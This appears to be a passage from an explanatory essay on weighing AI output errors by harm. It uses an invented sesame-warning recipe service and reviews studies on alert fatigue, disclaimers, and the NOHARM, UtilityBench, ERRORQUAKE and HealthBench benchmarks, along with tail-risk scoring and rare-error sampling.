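The cautious setting looks best. It adds 8,550 false warnings but prevents 90 missing warnings, which together are as harmful as 45,000 false ones. An even more cautious setting would prevent only ten more missing warnings, which are as harmful as 5,000 false ones, and would add another 47,500 false warnings.

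But about two-thirds of the warnings under the cautious setting are false, compared with 16% under the sparing one. Suppose, again using invented figures, that readers ignore 1% of true warnings under the sparing setting and 10% under the cautious one, and that an ignored warning does as much harm as a missing one.

| Setting | True warnings | Ignored | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
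| Sparing | 4,900 | 49 | 24,500 | 75,450 |
| Cautious | 4,990 | 499 | 249,500 | 264,000 |

The sparing setting is now much better. The cautious setting would keep its advantage only if readers ignored less than about 2.4% of its true warnings. A small loss of attention can reverse the choice because it affects nearly 5,000 true warnings, while the cautious setting's lower threshold adds only 90.

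The level of inattention matters less than how much it rises as false warnings increase. If readers ignored the same share of warnings under both settings, the cautious setting would remain better until that share passed 81%. A service therefore needs to know how its readers respond to more false warnings. Studies of hospital alerts and food labels provide some evidence, although neither is quite like a recipe page.

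### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, but doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. For drug-allergy alerts, the closest equivalent to a sesame warning, the range was 46% to 95%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

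Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Reviewers in the 23 studies judged 63.4% to 100% of drug-allergy alert overrides appropriate, which suggests that many of the alerts were unnecessary. But some overrides put patients in danger. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides made between 2009 and 2011 by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Of these, 68.2% were appropriate. The other 158 included 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain combinations of drugs. Although the practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, prescribers accepted only 40% of the rest.

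Several sources link overrides to the number of alerts. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook true alerts. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in which British nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study was cross-sectional, so busier wards might explain some of the difference.

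Doctors seem more likely to accept more relevant alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), and the rate was no lower in 2024 than in 2020 (60% in both years). They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had previously taken such a painkiller and 96% (912 of 949) for patients who had not. They apparently discounted a warning when the patient's history seemed to contradict it.

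The alerts can be useful despite high override rates. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with such alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm to patients. Turning all the alerts off would probably be worse than leaving them as they are.

These studies support the direction of the sesame example but not its figures. A doctor sees alerts all day and is trained to dismiss one. A home cook may see one recipe a week, and an allergic cook has a stronger reason to read it. Overriding an alert also interrupts a doctor's work and leaves a record, while a reader can skip a sesame notice without anyone knowing.

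### How people with allergies treat "may contain"

Canada's health ministry recommends that allergic shoppers avoid any product with a precautionary allergen label. *A Survey of Allergic Consumers and Allergists on Precautionary Allergen Labelling* reports that more than half buy such products anyway, and connects this with overuse of the labels and with shoppers' experience of eating labelled foods safely. Canadian tests found little or no allergen in 90% of products with such labels for egg, peanut or hazelnut.

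The remaining products can be dangerous. Some of the hazelnut products contained as much as 2,167 parts per million, and the amount could vary within a single batch. Shoppers who have often eaten the same biscuits safely have little reason to expect a dangerous amount. In a survey cited in *Food allergy issues among consumers*, 27% of respondents said that they or a relative had reacted to a food with a precautionary label.

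Shoppers also treat different wordings as different levels of risk. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Consumers on Food Allergy*, a survey in Lebanon, found that 17.5% of respondents always buy products labelled "may contain allergens", compared with 41.6% for "may contain traces of allergens" and 59.1% for products labelled as made in a facility that also processes allergens. A language model that varies its phrasing for style could therefore change how readers act even when the risk is the same. The recipe service should use one fixed sentence for each situation. "Contains sesame" should mean that an ingredient contains sesame, and a different sentence should name any ingredient that is in doubt.

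This evidence is more relevant to the recipe service than the hospital studies are, but it concerns accidental traces, and a shopper who accepts the risk of a trace might still never eat something labelled "contains sesame". However, a service with a very low threshold for flagging could print "contains sesame" on so many sesame-free dishes that readers come to treat it like "may contain".

### Disclaimers and marks of doubt

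A general disclaimer is the easiest precaution to add, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is weak. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers about health problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child. Five of the answers were inaccurate, and seven had a disclaimer. Between 11.3% and 35.7% of participants thought each inaccurate answer was accurate. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and about 41% to 89% for those without one.

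Participants also tended to mistake tentative answers for confident ones. One answer suggested that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", and more than a third of participants judged this inaccurate advice to be accurate. Putting "probably" in the middle of a sentence is therefore a poor way to flag a doubtful fact.

The survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the answers differed in several ways and everyone saw them in the same order. For example, the disclaimer that left the most people wanting a second opinion came with advice to ignore heartburn, which 76.5% had already recognised as inaccurate. They may have wanted a second opinion because the advice was bad.

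A smaller survey found no clear benefit from making a disclaimer more prominent. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. The average reported influence of the disclaimer ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5, and the differences were not statistically significant. The lowest average came from texts with no disclaimer, which suggests that people could not reliably report a disclaimer's influence. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

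Marking individual words or facts is more informative, but it can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with help from a language model that displayed its uncertainty in different ways. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often without helping them detect its errors. Marks on the relations between facts led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the model's displayed uncertainty instead of checking.

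Readers may also assume that unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a probe that scores spans of text, warns that people may think this text has been checked when it hasn't. Confident errors make this worse because they are the least likely to be marked. If the chilli crisp in a recipe is flagged and the tahini isn't, a reader may conclude that someone has approved the tahini.

### Choosing what the reader sees

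Suppose the service can't tell whether the chilli crisp in its noodle recipe contains peanuts. It could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the reader sees | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Specific flag | "Some brands of chilli crisp contain peanuts. Check the jar before using it." | The reader |
| General disclaimer | "AI wrote this recipe, and it may contain errors." | Nobody in particular |
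| Silent referral | Nothing, because the service holds the recipe until a reviewer has checked it | The reviewer |

The specific flag names the doubtful ingredient, gives the reason and tells the reader how to check it. This suits a recipe because the reader will have the jar at hand. The hospital evidence supports warnings that fit the case, and Denecke and Gabarron recommend pairing a warning with an action, although they did not test that design. A percentage such as "83% sure" would be less useful, since readers can't check it and may rely on it instead of looking at the jar. *U-Lens* (2026) takes a similar view of what readers need. It asked people to mark doubtful passages in long answers, then explain how they understood the doubt, what they might do next and what information would help.

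Like the supermarket recipe bot's notice, the general disclaimer doesn't show which ingredient is doubtful. People may learn from it that a machine wrote the text, but the service shouldn't count it as a safeguard for any critical fact.

Silent referral is better when the reader can't settle the question. A patient who sees "weekly (please check)" beside a methotrexate dose may have no way to check it at home, while a pharmacist can consult the record. The service has to hold the text until the reviewer has finished, or the reader has no protection in the meantime. It should also refer a text when any critical fact looks doubtful, even if the average confidence is high. Bouchard and colleagues found that the lowest score in an answer was a poor guide to its overall accuracy, but they suggest it may be preferable in high-risk uses.

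Referral could also resolve the sesame trade-off. The service could print warnings at the sparing threshold and send reviewers the 8,640 recipes a month that only the cautious threshold catches, 90 of which contain sesame. If the reviewers found all 90 and rejected the rest, readers would see almost the same number of false warnings as under the sparing threshold, and the service would miss only ten sesame recipes. If readers ignored 1% of true warnings, the total cost would be 30,900, less than half of the sparing threshold's 75,450. Even if the reviewers overlooked half of the 90, the total would be 53,175.

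These totals leave out the reviewers' time. At two minutes a recipe, they would need 288 hours a month. They would also face the same problem as the doctors. Only one recipe in 96 would contain sesame, so reviewers may start approving recipes without looking. The service can measure this by mixing in recipes known to contain sesame and counting how many the reviewers catch. Adding each decision to the ingredient table would reduce the workload.

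Reviewers could begin with facts that several checks have flagged. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit of 160 flagged items, of which experts confirmed 59 as real hallucinations and attributed 75 to checker mistakes. Wrong numeric thresholds were the most common kind of real error, at 42.4%. Items flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real errors 56.4% of the time, compared with 26.0% for items flagged in only one. However, a service that reviewed only items with repeated flags would have missed the 13 real errors flagged in a single arm.

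## Scoring errors by the harm they could do

Training, abstention and flags all change which errors reach the reader, but the recipe service still has to check whether its recipes have become safer. It can assign an error cost to each error in a test set and combine the costs into a single score. The method of combining them matters, because two models can score the same under one method and differ tenfold under another.

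### Mean, worst of k and CVaR

The severity-weighted mean is the total harm of all errors divided by the number of outputs. To calculate the worst of k, the tester has the model answer each request k times, scores only the most harmful answer, and averages those scores over many requests. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which appeared earlier as a training target, is the average harm over the worst few per cent of outputs. All three summarise many outputs, unlike the geometric score from the air traffic study, which applies to a single output.

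Suppose two more invented models each write 1,000 texts. Model C makes 8 errors of harm 10 each and 2 errors of harm 1,000 each. Model D makes 100 errors of harm 20.8 each. Total harm is 2,080 units for each model, a mean of 2.08 per text. The worst 1% of texts, or ten texts, contains all of Model C's errors and averages 208 units of harm per text, compared with 20.8 for Model D.

| Invented example | Model C | Model D |
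|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted mean | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Worst of 16 | 32.7 | 16.9 |
| Worst of 100 | 186 | 20.8 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 41.6 | 20.8 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 208 | 20.8 |

(The worst-of-k rows assume that errors fall at random, so every request carries the same risk.)

The two models score the same over the worst 10% and differ tenfold over the worst 1%. A developer who sees the results before choosing the percentage can therefore choose one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

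A high CVaR is a sign that the mean depends heavily on a few uncertain error costs. The costs of the worst errors are usually the least certain. If the 1,000 should have been 10,000, Model C's mean rises to 20.08 and Model D's stays at 2.08. Some would object to using CVaR at all, because Models C and D do the same harm if the error costs are accurate, and preferring Model D would then count the severe errors twice.

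The worst of k also depends on how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose two models each leave out 5% of sesame warnings. One always fails on the same 5% of recipes, so only 5% of recipes lack the warning in the worst of 16 attempts. The other has a 5% chance of failing on any recipe in each attempt, so 56% of recipes lack the warning in at least one of 16 attempts. If each reader sees one attempt, both models do the same harm, but they need different remedies. The service can protect readers from the second model by generating several versions and warning if any mentions sesame. This wouldn't help with the first model, because every version would leave out the same warnings.

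### When a tail score adds little

For the recipe service's original two models, CVaR adds almost nothing to the mean. With a missing warning scored at 500 and a false one at 1, the worst 1% of recipes average 50.9 for Model A and 250.1 for Model B. Those figures are about 100 times the means (0.51 and 2.50), because nearly all the harm comes from that 1%.

Both models average exactly 500 over the worst 0.1%. That group contains only 100 items, and each model omits at least 100 warnings, so missing warnings fill the group for both models and the score doesn't show that Model B omits five times as many. CVaR is more useful for patient summaries, where the harm from an error can range from a rash to a death.

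*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 language models, most of them now old. Three language-model judges rated the answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. Each kind of harm received a value h between 0 and 1 and added −log(1 − h) to the prompt's risk score. CVaR was the average risk score over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45.

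The results of Abhishek and colleagues only weakly support their claim that averages hide large differences in the tail. The mean and CVaR rank the models in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whenever two models' tails differ more than twofold, their means differ at least 2.8-fold, so a developer who looked only at the mean would have chosen almost the same models.

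The logarithm made a difference. On a scale that stops at 1, 10 of the 11 models had a CVaR between 0.96 and 1.00, which made them hard to tell apart. A severity scale with a low ceiling has the same effect as the recipe service's maximum of 500.

### NOHARM and the harm of leaving things out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, scored medical advice by the harm it could do to a patient. They started with 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for help, and rewrote the details to protect the patients. Each case also has ten variants with changes that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks across ten specialties.

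The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1, meaning that taking it could do severe harm, to 9, meaning that leaving it out could. An error counts as severe only if all three gave the action the same extreme rating.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion, but more slowly and with other drugs to reduce the reaction.

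The latest version of the study, from 2026, compares 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Following a system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools made the fewest errors, and every system did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed.

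A hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the language models. In the first version of the study, safety was highest at intermediate levels of restraint, so a model can be dangerous by saying too little as well as too much.

The main score is an F1 that weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. They did not ask anyone whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the weights are reasonable for comparing models but unsuitable as error costs for setting a threshold.

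The researchers checked two ways a model might earn an undeserved score. The first was writing long answers that cover every possibility, but a penalty for excess length left the ranking almost unchanged. The second was training on the test. To check for this, they published 30% of the cases, kept the rest private, and gave two models the published answers. Both models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the tested systems showed that pattern.

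The percentages describe the harm that could result if a doctor treated the advice as complete and followed it exactly, so they are not rates of injury. The grader often counted an action as omitted when the advice only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The cases came from outpatient consultations difficult enough for a doctor to seek help, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or simpler visits.

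### Physicians with and without the model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US physicians. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The same grader scored the plans using the same rubrics.

Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below the leading models working alone. When they used the model, they sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their own versions and the model's advice, because the physicians and the model had overlooked different things.

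A model's score is a poor estimate of the final text's safety if a person edits the model's output. A recipe service whose editors rewrite the model's drafts should score the published recipes as well as the drafts, because an editor may delete a sesame warning that the model got right.

### A separate cost for every question

NOHARM sorts errors into three levels of harm. UtilityBench sets a separate error penalty for each of its 15,000 questions. Half of the questions come from 17 existing tests and have an answer. The other half lack necessary information or contain a false premise, so the model should decline to answer or correct the premise.

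One of these questions asks for the best treatment for a 51-year-old woman with trembling hands and lists four drugs but gives no diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol chose propranolol, while Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer. The benchmark sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 14.56, compared with a median of 2 across all questions.

A right answer or a correct refusal earns 1, an unneeded refusal loses 2, and a wrong answer loses that question's error cost. Lei and colleagues combine these utilities into a score called UtilityAUC. They sort a model's responses from most to least confident, then keep only the first, the first two, the first three and so on, each time replacing the rest with refusals and recording the average utility. UtilityAUC is the area under the curve of these averages, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 the best. An error with a high cost lowers the score more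 if the model was confident about it, because it is then included in more of the averages.

The main comparison covered 20 models and used only two levels of confidence, one for answers and one for refusals. Six of the models showed the main pattern.

| | Right on answerable questions | Declined unanswerable questions | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
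| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

The first five models are almost equally accurate, but their utility ranges from 0.635 to 0.820. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most accurate of all 20 models, yet GPT-5 has slightly higher utility because it declines more of the questions that have no answer.

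The individual costs explain less of these results than the benchmark's design might suggest. The first five models rank in the same order by utility as by the share of unanswerable questions they declined, so a developer could have learned much the same from the two percentages. The costs matter more in a comparison by subject between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had the highest utility of all. Sol answers more questions, which gives it an advantage on subjects where errors have low costs, but its wrong answers reduce its utility more where those costs are high.

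Reasoning before answering made all four models tested more accurate, but it also made them answer more of the questions they should have declined. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 76.6% at the highest reasoning setting, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 78.5% to 62.5%. Its utility rose from 0.699 to 0.732, while MiMo V2.5's fell from 0.748 to 0.691 and the other two models' barely changed.

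Sorting responses by the confidence each model reported helped more consistently. In tests by Lei and colleagues, it raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065 in every comparison, though the gains were smaller when the prompt already invited the model to refuse. A prompt that told models to consider the consequences of an error beat a plain invitation to refuse on only one of four models. This fits the earlier evidence that a warning in the prompt is not enough to make a model careful.

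Two parts of the benchmark are open to dispute. One is the costs, which come from language models whose ranking only partly matched that of the student judges (a correlation of 0.71). The agreement went beyond both groups rating medicine above trivia. When the researchers shuffled the models' costs among questions from the same source 9,999 times, no shuffle produced a correlation as high.

The ranking of models also depends on the penalty for an unneeded refusal. It is fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4, changes noticeably at 8 and changes a great deal from 16 upwards. A hospital with idle pharmacists and one with overworked pharmacists could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same test results.

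### Equal error rates and different tails

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) examined whether models with the same error rate make equally serious errors. The study tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 10,000 factual questions. Language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (largely invented), in steps of 0.5.

To describe a model's tail, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

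log₁₀ N = a − bm

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each additional point of severity. If b is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of the errors is severe.

The 21 models form 210 pairs. In 31 pairs, the error rates were within five percentage points of each other but the 95% confidence intervals for b did not overlap. The number of such pairs rose to 85 with scores that the paper describes as a human consensus. Wang concludes that developers should report b together with the error rate.

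The pair that Wang presents as the clearest example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, does not support this well. Both models had an error rate of 58.6%. Scaled to a million questions, their error counts do not show that DeepSeek has the more dangerous tail, although its lower slope (0.655, versus 1.122 for Ministral) suggests that it does.

| Errors per million questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
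|---|---|---|
| Severity 1.5 or more | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| Severity 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| Severity 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| Severity 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek made as many errors of severity 3 or more as Ministral, and fewer at lower levels. The slopes are misleading because the method chooses a separate cut-off for each model and ignores errors below it. In the full run, it fitted DeepSeek's slope to all of the model's errors and Ministral's only to errors of 2.5 or more, so the two slopes describe different ranges of severity.

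The same problem affects the study's finding about size. With the automatic cut-offs, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b). With a fixed cut-off of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, meaning larger models had lighter tails. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small errors, but a higher share of their errors are catastrophic inventions. That may be true, but a developer should not choose a model by size based on a result whose sign depends on the cut-off.

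Wang set pass marks for several checks in advance and reports the failures. When the nine severity levels were merged into seven, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.43 with the original; with five levels, it was 0.16. The correction for judges who exaggerated errors narrowly missed its pass mark. Errors on easy questions also poorly predicted the number of severe errors on hard ones, coming within a factor of 1.5 for only four of the 21 models.

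A simpler comparison still supports the broader claim. Wang directly compared the number of errors of severity 3 or more and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar error rates. Across all the models, these errors ranged from about 3,000 to 63,000 per million questions. Gemma-3-4B had the most and Qwen3-Next-80B had one of the lowest counts, although Gemma-3-4B made fewer errors overall. The size of that gap is uncertain because the second judge often failed to return a score for small models. Still, counting severe errors doesn't require a different cut-off for each model, and it answers the developer's question more directly than a slope does.

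### Repeated answers in HealthBench

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, made worst-of-k scoring prominent in medical testing. It contains 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). That survey reports that average scores doubled within a year but worst-case performance was a third lower. OpenAI's o3 model averages 59.8% in a chart from the company, so a drop of a third would leave it with about 40%.

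These percentages are shares of the available points, so a score of 59.8% does not mean that four answers in ten were dangerous. On the same chart, o3 scores 31.6% on a subset of harder conversations and 92.8% on a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated. The drop from the average to the worst answer is more informative, because it shows that a user who asks the same question again may receive much worse advice.

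*HealthBench Professional*, one of the newer versions, tests tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians settle the rubric for each example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The developers chose examples partly because they were difficult for OpenAI's leading models. Using difficult examples helps to track progress, but it makes the average score a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

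Two benchmarks test mental health specifically. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a subset of the original benchmark, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a new test the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while this one covers the wider range of conversations people have with chatbots. That makes the average score more representative but gives emergencies less influence on it, so the developer needs to score emergencies separately.

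### What a judge can score reliably

All these tests use language models as judges, and the judges are much more reliable on some questions than on others. NOHARM's judge only had to decide whether a plan included each listed action. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 between physicians.

ERRORQUAKE's judges rated severity on a nine-level scale. Agreement between single judges was 0.37, and the average of two judges had a reliability of 0.55. A person audited 340 answers that the judges had scored at 2 and found that a third were correct or had only a trivial flaw. Three human experts using the same scale were more consistent, with a reliability of 0.85 for their average. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites another study in which agreement between language models on absolute scores was 0.04, although each model was consistent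 with itself.

The studies used different measures of agreement, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But the results support having people set the severity of each possible error in advance and using the judge only to detect which errors occurred. For a recipe, a person decides once that a missing sesame warning carries a penalty of 500, and the judge checks whether the warning is there.

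Changing the judge can also change the score. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded HealthBench answers with Gemma-4-31B instead of the original GPT-4.1. Compared with the scores OpenAI had reported, the model gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on the hard subset, and 6.4 points lower on the validated criteria. A developer should therefore compare two models only if the same judge has graded both.

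### How to improve a score without improving safety

The easiest way to manipulate both the mean and CVaR is to add easy recipes to the test. If the tester adds 1,000 flawless recipes for boiled rice to Model C's test, its mean and the average over its worst 1% both halve, even though the model hasn't changed. The service can prevent this by fixing the test set in advance and reporting missing warnings as a share of the recipes that contain sesame.

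CVaR also ignores everything outside the tail. A model with an error of harm 20.8 in each of its 1,000 texts has the same CVaR as Model D but does ten times as much harm, a difference that shows up in the mean.

A developer can make the worst of k answers score the same as the average by switching off the randomness in the model's output. The k answers are then identical, and all of them may leave out the sesame warning. Testers should use the same settings that readers will get and state k, since a small k makes any unreliable model look better.

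Refusals can distort the other scores. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that a model may appear less risky because it refused or deflected the prompt. In UtilityBench, half of the questions should be refused, so a program that refuses everything averages −0.5 per question. A model that answers every answerable question correctly but never refuses would average about −2.1, if each wrong answer loses 5.12 points, the benchmark's average penalty. The second model could be far more useful to someone whose questions nearly always have an answer. Tests of a service should therefore include a realistic share of unanswerable requests.

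In NOHARM, a model could reduce omissions by recommending every possible action. The F1 score discourages this because inappropriate recommendations lower it, but a developer who quoted only the share of missed actions would overlook them. A recipe service has the same problem if it counts missing warnings but not false ones.

The slope in ERRORQUAKE is flawed because a model can improve it by making more small errors, which make the severe ones a smaller share of the total. For example, if a model starts getting hundreds of unimportant dates slightly wrong, its tail looks lighter even though it still makes all the same severe errors. Counting severe errors directly avoids this problem.

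### Which numbers to report together

Reporting a few figures together guards against most of these tricks. The figures below are for the recipe service's original models, using its invented error costs of 500 and 1.

| Invented figures, per month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing warnings, out of 5,000 sesame recipes | 100 (2%) | 500 (10%) |
| False warnings, out of 95,000 other recipes | 950 (1%) | 95 (0.1%) |
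| Sesame marked "unknown" when the ingredients settle it | 0 | 0 |
| Severity-weighted mean per recipe | 0.51 | 2.50 |
| Average harm in the worst 1% | 50.9 | 250.1 |

The first two rows matter most because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of how bad an error is. A reader who disagrees with the 500-to-1 ratio can apply a different one to the same counts. The third row would show if a model had become safer only by avoiding definite answers. The mean is the figure to minimise if the error costs are right, and the worst 1% shows how much of the harm is concentrated in a few recipes.

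A service that handles several kinds of severe error should give each its own row. For patient summaries, these might be wrong doses, wrong intervals and missing instructions to stop a drug. If its grader assigns risk levels, the service should also report how often they are too low, as the air traffic study did with its downgrade rate. It should include the worst of k only if readers can ask for the same text again or the service generates several drafts.

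Evaluators should also report the number of errors behind each tail figure. Model C's average of 208 comes almost entirely from two severe errors in 1,000 texts. If the test had happened to contain only one of them, the average would have been 108.

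## Measuring how often a rare error happens

A test that contained two severe errors could easily have contained none, and a developer might then conclude that the model never makes them. A test with no severe errors is stronger evidence when more of its texts could have contained one.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a share p of a model's sesame recipes lack the warning. If a tester checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because a higher miss rate would rarely produce such a clean result. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution, which at this confidence level is

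p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If no events occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the event rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in series of more than 30 patients. After 30 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be almost 10%.

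To show that fewer than 0.1% of sesame recipes lack the warning, the recipe service needs to check about 3,000 sesame recipes and find no missing warnings. Only 5% of its recipes contain sesame, so a random sample would need about 60,000 recipes. Detecting a bad model takes far fewer. Model A leaves out 2% of its sesame warnings, so a tester has a 95% chance of finding a missing warning within the first 150 sesame recipes.

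A model with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, usually fails this test. It averages 1.5 misses in 3,000 recipes, so it has only a 22% chance of making none and passing. A larger test can allow a few misses and still establish the same bound.

| Misses allowed | Sesame recipes needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if it is 0.02% |
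|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% | 75% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 93% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% | Over 99% |

The service has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it retests on a fresh sample of 3,000 each time the model fails, a model with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The rule also works for subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it can put an upper limit on a risk for patients of one age or sex. If the recipe service checks 60 halva recipes and finds no misses, it can conclude only that the miss rate on halva is below 5%, no matter how many noodle recipes the model got right.

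Combining such bounds gives an overall bound that is too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the service tests 300 recipes from each of ten equally common kinds of dish and finds no misses. The bound for each kind is 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 1%. But the 3,000 recipes together give a bound of 0.1%, because an overall miss rate near 1% would be very unlikely to produce no misses in all ten samples.

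### Sampling by hazard

The 57,000 sesame-free recipes in the random sample don't help tighten the bound, because a recipe without sesame can't lack a sesame warning. The service should sample sesame recipes directly, then multiply each group's error rate by its share of published recipes to estimate the rate in real use. A miss rate of 0.1% among sesame recipes comes to 0.005% of all recipes, or five a month. Measuring false warnings requires a separate sample of sesame-free recipes.

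The service can go further and oversample the sesame recipes most likely to fail. This saves effort if failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found such clusters in school arithmetic. The researchers made about 100,000 versions of each of nine problems by changing the names and numbers, then gave them to three small models. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from versions that used the fraction 2/7.

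Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its size takes 10 million random trials. Their method starts with random versions of a problem, shifts the sampling towards values that appeared in failures, and reweights the results. It needed 156 times fewer trials on one problem but at most about 17 times fewer on the others, and it saved almost nothing where errors were spread evenly. They also counted a failure only when the model's most common answer over several attempts was wrong, which filters out random slips. A recipe service publishes a single attempt, so its failures may cluster less around particular values.

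Here is an invented test with 1,000 recipes of each kind. The model writes extra recipes for the rare kind.

| Where the sesame is | Recipes per month | Misses in 1,000 tested | Expected misses per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as sesame or tahini | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| In a compound food such as hummus | 900 | 2 | 1.8 |
| In a rarer food such as halva | 100 | 30 | 3 |
| All | 5,000 | 32 of 3,000 | 4.8 |

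Without reweighting, 32 misses in 3,000 would suggest a rate of 1.07%, or 53 missing warnings a month. The reweighted estimate is 0.096%, or about five a month.

This estimate is below 0.1%, but the test doesn't prove that the true rate is that low. Even with no missing warnings in a thousand recipes from the first group, the miss rate there could still be 0.3%, which would mean 12 missing warnings a month from that group alone. Oversampling halva is a good way to find and fix failures, but a strict bound on the total rate still requires testing thousands of the common recipes.

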